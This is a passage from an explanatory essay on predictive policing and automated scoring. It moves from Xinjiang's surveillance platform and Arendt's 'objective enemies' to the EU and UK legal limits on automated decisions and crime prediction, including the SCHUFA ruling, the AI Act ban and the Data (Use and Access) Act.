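The Chinese embassy in London called the leaks "pure fabrication and fake news". It said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres that taught Mandarin, job skills and law to prevent terrorism, and that trainees had full personal freedom and could go home regularly. The embassy said thousands of terrorist incidents had taken place between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since. The government also said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

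Rioters in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013 onwards. But three years without an attack do not show that the platform picked the right people, just as a year without offences would not show that a judge was right to lock up all 200 flagged defendants in the earlier example.

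The denial that the documents are authentic is weak. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they followed the official templates exactly. The manual required staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, which is hard to reconcile with full personal freedom. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, a conclusion China rejected.

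### Suppliers, and the platform since 2020

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the origins of the technology. Its reporters concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years (republished in Fortune, 2025). Much of the evidence on Xinjiang came from emails and a database leaked from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm. According to The Independent, the freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained the leaked material, and reporters checked phone numbers in it and compared it with public records.

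Landasoft had been a sales agent for IBM's i2, software that investigators use to map connections between people. It then copied i2 and built a predictive policing platform that marked hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police. The AP also found that Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold storage and cloud software to police in the two regions, or to organisations that supplied the police with data, as late as 2022.

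Most documents showing how police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform date from before 2020, so its use in 2025 and 2026 is much less clear. The regional government said in December 2019 that everyone in the centres had "graduated", but it is not known to have closed the platform. By then officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose Uyghurs for factory work in other provinces. In January 2020 a procurement document showed that CETC had built a system of the same name, for about $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live.

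### Objective enemies and possible crimes

The political theorist Hannah Arendt described a similar logic in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). The police of an ordinary dictatorship look for people they suspect of acting against the ruler or wanting to. Arendt argued that the Nazi and Soviet police went on to hunt "objective enemies", whom the government defined by category, whatever they thought or wanted. She compared such a person to the carrier of a disease, who is dangerous without intending harm.

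Police who think this way can act without evidence that anyone has done something, on the basis of what Arendt called the "possible crime", an offence that officials deduce someone in that position could commit. Her example was the Moscow trials of the 1930s. Stalin's officials reasoned that a crisis might topple him and that his old comrades might then take power and make a deal with Hitler. Prosecutors therefore accused them of having plotted this.

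Much of this applies to Xinjiang, where officials detained people for having relatives abroad or for being young. When they ran out of the people they had first looked for, they went after others to meet their quotas. Ms. T's calls mattered to them only because of what a woman with a sister abroad might do.

The enemies Arendt described were defined by doctrine, according to their race or class, whereas most of the rules in the app mention neither religion nor ethnicity. Even so, Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list was Uyghur, although Uyghurs made up only 80% of residents in the area. If officials had applied neutral rules evenly, about 400 of the 2,000 people would have belonged to other groups. Officials were therefore selecting by ethnicity at some stage between the rules and the camps. Xinjiang also went further than the Moscow trials in one respect, because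 its officials could detain someone without naming any crime, while Stalin's prosecutors had to invent a plot.

### Does prediction strengthen authoritarian rule?

Véliz argues that surveillance and prediction together give the powerful control, and Xinjiang is the clearest example. But the Chinese government was already authoritarian, so Xinjiang alone can't show that prediction made its rule stronger.

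*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole country, offers better evidence. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. It found that local police bought more facial recognition after a quarter with more unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) went with about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter.

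Whether the purchases reduced unrest is harder to establish, because the places that buy most are those with the most trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which no police force controls. They asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where police already had more facial recognition. If a is the amount police had bought, in standard deviations from the average, their basic estimate is:

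effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23a

The effect is 0.92 at the average level of purchases and 0.69, a quarter lower, at one standard deviation above the average. Where police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from richer or better-run local governments.

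Companies that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest also benefited. Two years later, they had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49% increase, and were three times as likely to begin exporting. The paper concludes that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other.

The study is limited evidence about prediction, because a face match is not a forecast. Its main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang. The study does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Its results suggest that these tools help an existing autocracy stay in power. This is a narrower claim than saying that prediction turns free countries into autocracies.

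Defenders of predictive tools can reply that the harm in Xinjiang came from the lack of court review rather than the software. In 1937 Stalin's police set regional quotas for arrests, and the Soviet state executed more than 600,000 people within two years without computers. Officials in Xinjiang also filled quotas with people no algorithm had chosen. By contrast, Dutch judges struck down the rules for SyRI, and an American driver stopped by police because of a travel pattern can at least sue.

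This reply is largely right, but a court helps only if it is independent. ICIJ also published the case of a Uyghur man who had a lawyer and still got ten years in prison, for acts such as urging colleagues to pray and avoid pornography. Independent courts can also be slow. The Pasco sheriff's visits went on for years before a lawsuit ended them.

But prediction lets such a government watch more people at lower cost. Arendt described how the tsar's secret police drew each suspect on a card, with coloured circles for friends and for friends of friends, and could add people only until the card was full. The platform has no such limit. Checking the 1.87 million Zapya users by hand, at ten minutes each, would have kept more than 150 officials busy for a year. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer new officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the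 recruits went into desk jobs.

In Xinjiang, prediction saved labor only in choosing whom to check. The government had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes since 2014, and the platform gave them more names than they could check properly. Prediction widened repression, but repression still seemed to require a lot of labor. If software takes over the checking too, the government would need fewer officials, leaving fewer people who could ask a villager whether he had been in the fields and let him go.

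## European limits on deciding by prediction

Police in Xinjiang could send people to camps based on a computer's flag because no court could stop them. The European Union has independent courts and specific rules on automated decisions and crime prediction. These rules are strict when a machine decides alone, but they give much less protection when an official makes the final decision, as in most of the cases described so far.

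### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, for example by profiling them, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

- it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights;
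- the person has explicitly agreed.

Even then, the person must be able to ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the decision.

For years it was unclear whether Article 22 covered companies that only calculate scores and leave the decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this in a case usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

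The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

The judges held that the score itself met all three conditions of Article 22. "Decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected the woman significantly, because banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low.

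Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe people in her position no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give them one because it usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Chicago's police were in the bank's position, since they never obtained a copy of the algorithm behind their list.

In SCHUFA, the judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. But the prohibition covers a score only if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and they set no numerical threshold for that. The Dutch judges who struck down SyRI had left open whether its risk reports were automated decisions. After SCHUFA, the answer would depend partly on how often the analysts dropped a flagged case.

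The GDPR does not govern police and criminal courts when they deal with crime. A separate EU directive contains a similar rule for them, but the only safeguard it names is the right to human intervention.

### What the company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too low. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not providing "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, responsible for enforcing that decision, asked the CJEU what the company had to do to comply.

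According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its ruling, a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It might do this by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either.

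If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not deny customers access to trade secrets as a general rule. In Wisconsin, Northpointe could keep the COMPAS formula secret, even from the judges who upheld Loomis's sentence.

According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, a good way to explain a decision is to show how different data would change the result. But Huang and Grote warned that such an explanation can leave a mistake in the file hidden.

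### An invented refusal

Suppose a woman asks a city's loan fund for €2,000 to replace her boiler. The fund buys scores from a private company, which starts everyone at 700 points and takes off 50 for each missed payment and 50 for having moved in the past year. The fund refuses people who score below 600. The woman has moved recently and has two missed payments on file, one of which belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, so she scores 550.

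The fund tells her that an employee made the decision. But if it refused 194 of the 200 applicants who scored below 600 last year, SCHUFA suggests that the score was itself the decision. The company must then show that one of the three exceptions applies and explain the score to her.

The company could truthfully tell her that she would have reached 600 if she had lived at her address for a year. She might then wait a year and apply again, without learning that another tenant's missed payment had been counted against her. But the Austrian ruling also entitles her to know which of her data the company used. Once she sees two missed payments, she can point out that one is not hers. Her corrected score is 600, and she gets the loan.

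If the fund's staff read every applicant's bank statements and refused only 110 of the 200, the score might be one factor among several, and Article 22 might not apply. The woman could still ask for her data and have the mistake corrected under the GDPR, but she would lose the special right to contest the decision, even though the same mistake had harmed her in the same way.

If both missed payments were hers, the rulings would help her less. She could explain to an employee that she had been in hospital when the bills arrived. But neither ruling specifies how much weight the employee should give her explanation, and she cannot prove that she will repay the loan.

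### Passenger data and self-learning systems

The CJEU has gone further in a case about state screening of air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to national police units, which check them against databases and "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, asked the courts to strike the system down.

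In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It was the second time the court had assessed a passenger-data scheme against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Irion, 2022, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). According to the judgment, manual checks in 2018 and 2019 cleared at least five of every six people the automated screening flagged. That error rate is lower than in the invented city, where more than nine in ten flags were wrong, but still high. The judges therefore required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria, before anyone acts on it.

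The court also ruled out self-learning systems, for two reasons quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment. The first is that, under the directive's wording, criteria are not "pre-determined" if a program can change them or their weights without a human reviewing the change.

The second reason does not depend on the directive's wording. The judges wrote that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger. A passenger who cannot learn why they were matched cannot properly challenge the match, and a judge cannot check it, so the Charter's right to an effective remedy would offer little protection.

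The first of these two reasons might not apply to a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because it does not change its own criteria. The second would still apply if nobody can say why the model picked out a particular passenger. Neither would apply to the invented city's point system, although it is a crude predictor.

The court did not require police to publish their criteria, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they sue, the judge must always be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence. The passengers must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten national security. This is close to the Austrian solution for trade secrets, and it answers the common argument that disclosure would help offenders avoid detection.

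EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived. Its objection was reasonable, because the ruling still allows police to search the records of millions of travellers not suspected of any crime, though it limits how they do so.

### Police data analysis in Germany

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar power. Laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to link their databases and analyse them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Hesse was already doing this with hessenDATA, a platform built on software from Palantir, the American company behind ELITE.

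The judges accepted that police may have good reason to connect files they already hold. But linking files can produce something new, such as a detailed picture of a person's life or a suspicion that no single file would support. Police databases also hold information about witnesses, victims and people who have reported crimes, and an open-ended search can cast suspicion on them.

The judges therefore tied the conditions for a search to how intrusive it is. If the law strictly limits the data and methods, police may search fairly freely. If it permits almost any data and method, they may search only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The judges mentioned self-learning systems and assessments of how dangerous a person is as methods that make a search more intrusive. Both state laws failed because they set hardly any limits on data or methods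 while allowing police to act well before any specific danger existed.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. The complainants did not have to show that the software had flagged them. In the United States, Schott could challenge the tip behind his traffic stop only after deputies had searched his car.

Hesse passed a more detailed law in the summer of 2023, and its police kept using hessenDATA. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg have since passed laws allowing their police to use Palantir platforms. The GFF, a German civil liberties organisation, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025.

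### The ban on predicting crime

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics (Article 5(1)(d)). The reason given in the Act's preamble is that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

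The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, go through the elements of the ban one by one. They are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the ban differently.

The ban applies only to AI systems. A points formula that an analyst adds up by hand is probably not one, so the Pasco sheriff's manual might have fallen outside it.

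For the Commission, a prediction about a person's offending can concern a future offence or one that may be in progress, and can be made at any stage from patrol to parole. The Commission excludes predictions about companies and about minor offences that the law treats as administrative.

**Profiling or personality traits.** Profiling has the same broad meaning as in the GDPR and includes applying a profile built from data on other offenders to a new person. The preamble's examples of personality traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

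The ban is limited by the word "solely", so a system that also uses other information can fall outside it. The Commission says this information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force could not take a tool outside the ban by adding one token fact.

The ban also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the activity. For example, if two suspects have chatted online about buying guns, detectives may use AI to analyse their cars' movements.

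The Commission reads the exception more broadly than its wording suggests. In one example it regards as allowed, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial uses a tool that considers age group, income, employment and the records of people in similar cases. But the verifiable facts concern the crime the defendant is already accused of, while the tool estimates whether he will commit another, a question Véliz says defendants cannot answer.

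Whether using the score of the 23-year-old man in the invented city broke the ban would therefore depend on who used it. Police would probably break the ban if they visited him because of his five points, without suspecting him of a particular crime. If they arrested him for burglary and a judge then read the same score at his bail hearing, the judge probably would not break it.

### What escapes

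The table applies the Commission's reading to systems from earlier sections, as if they had operated in the EU.

| System | Covered by the ban? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list | Probably, where it predicted shooters | Predicting who will be a victim is not predicting an offence |
| Pasco's list of schoolchildren | Probably, if software produced it | The Commission gives a similar tool for children as an example |
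| COMPAS at sentencing | Probably not | A judge decides, after a conviction |
| PredPol | No | It forecasts places |
| Border Patrol's route flags | Possibly | Profiling includes a person's movements, but the agency could cite national security |
| Dutch childcare model | Probably not | It predicted mistakes, not crimes |

The Dutch model would probably also fall under Article 5(1)(c), which bans certain kinds of social scoring. One of the Commission's examples closely follows the childcare scandal, with dual nationality as a criterion, labels such as gross negligence, and families driven into debt.

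Place-based tools fall outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. However, if police add a street's score to a profile of someone who lives there, the Commission treats the result as a prediction about that person. It does not extend this treatment to a resident whom an officer stops for walking through an area the tool has flagged.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and that the guidelines do not explain where national security ends and ordinary policing begins. A system sold for both purposes must comply, but a separate system for an intelligence service does not have to.

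Police tools that fall outside the ban because they also use other facts are "high-risk", so their makers and users must manage risks, check data quality and provide competent human oversight. The Dutch probation service's OxRec shows why these duties matter. The Commission cited it in a footnote on what crime prediction offers the police, and a year later Dutch inspectors reported the errors in OxRec's program.

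### The right to an explanation, and when it starts

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover because a human took part. If a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Someone whose probation officer had relied on OxRec could have asked how much the tool had counted in the decision.

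The right applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent one, and national or EU law can restrict it, for example to protect police investigations. It doesn't give people access to the underlying evidence or oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. In Stewart's small sample of court cases, people who got a detailed explanation but no evidence always lost.

The EU has also changed the timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. The position in December 2026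 is:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 on automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking the bans | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in policing, courts, benefits and credit | 2 December 2027 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from August 2026, because the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the article among the exceptions to the general starting date. The right may be hard to use before December 2027. The EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so an agency could argue that no system officially counts as one yet. The EU also postponed the duty to tell people that such a system has helped to make a decision about them,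 so for now people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that they have reason to ask for one.

A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. The ban on crime prediction has no grace period for older systems.

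A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether it can fine its own public authorities, which are the main users of these tools. No fine for crime prediction has been widely reported so far. The inspection that led the Dutch probation service to pause OxRec did not depend on the ban.

### Britain moves the other way

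Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions apart from the three exceptions. The new rules generally permit them, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. The stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

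In the invented refusal, a British scoring company would no longer need a contract, a specific law or the woman's consent. She could still demand that a human look at the two missed payments, but she would lose the prohibition, which protects people who never complain. Most people don't complain, so this is a substantial change, although someone who does contest her score is in much the same position as before.

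Under the new law, a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. British courts might therefore reach the same conclusion as the CJEU did in SCHUFA, but they don't have to follow CJEU rulings made after Britain left the EU. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow or widen the rule without a new act of parliament.

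British police have similar permission, with more room for secrecy. They may withhold the notice and the chance to respond when necessary to protect an investigation or public security, provided an officer reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. This review gives some protection against a machine's mistake, but the officer conducts it without hearing from the person concerned.

Defenders of the change argue that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation even where the risk was small. A prompt automatic decision with a good appeal can serve people better than a slow human one, and a prohibition does little for applicants who want an answer. The case for the change depends on whether appeals work. Robodebt also let people respond, but many never saw the letter or could no longer find their payslips.

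### Too many exceptions or too many rules

European critics disagree about whether the EU's rules are too strict or too weak. Campaigners say the ban lets police keep most of the tools they already use. They argue that agencies can get around the word "solely" by adding a few facts or an official's signature, and that national security is exempt. Police also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, so outsiders may never learn which tools to question.

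These objections are strong because the exceptions match the way officials work. Judges, probation officers and welfare inspectors nearly always make the final decision themselves. The Dutch data protection authority, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, holds that human involvement must contribute to a decision and cannot be merely symbolic. That test is sensible but hard to apply from outside. With OxRec, for example, nobody could work out afterwards what the officers' own judgement had added.

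Other critics think the EU asks too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus has mostly gained time without fixing this. The Commission acknowledges that crime prediction can help police forces with few resources to detect and deter offences. A force that drops a tool because it requires too much paperwork may go back to officers' hunches, which are no easier to contest.

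How much the rules reduce accuracy depends on the task. Requiring a readable formula seems to reduce it little when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, since age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. The loss could be larger for passenger screening, because smugglers change their routes and a self-learning system might detect the new pattern before an analyst does. Under the CJEU's ruling, an analyst has to find the pattern and rewrite the criteria, which takes longer but leaves a record that a judge can read.
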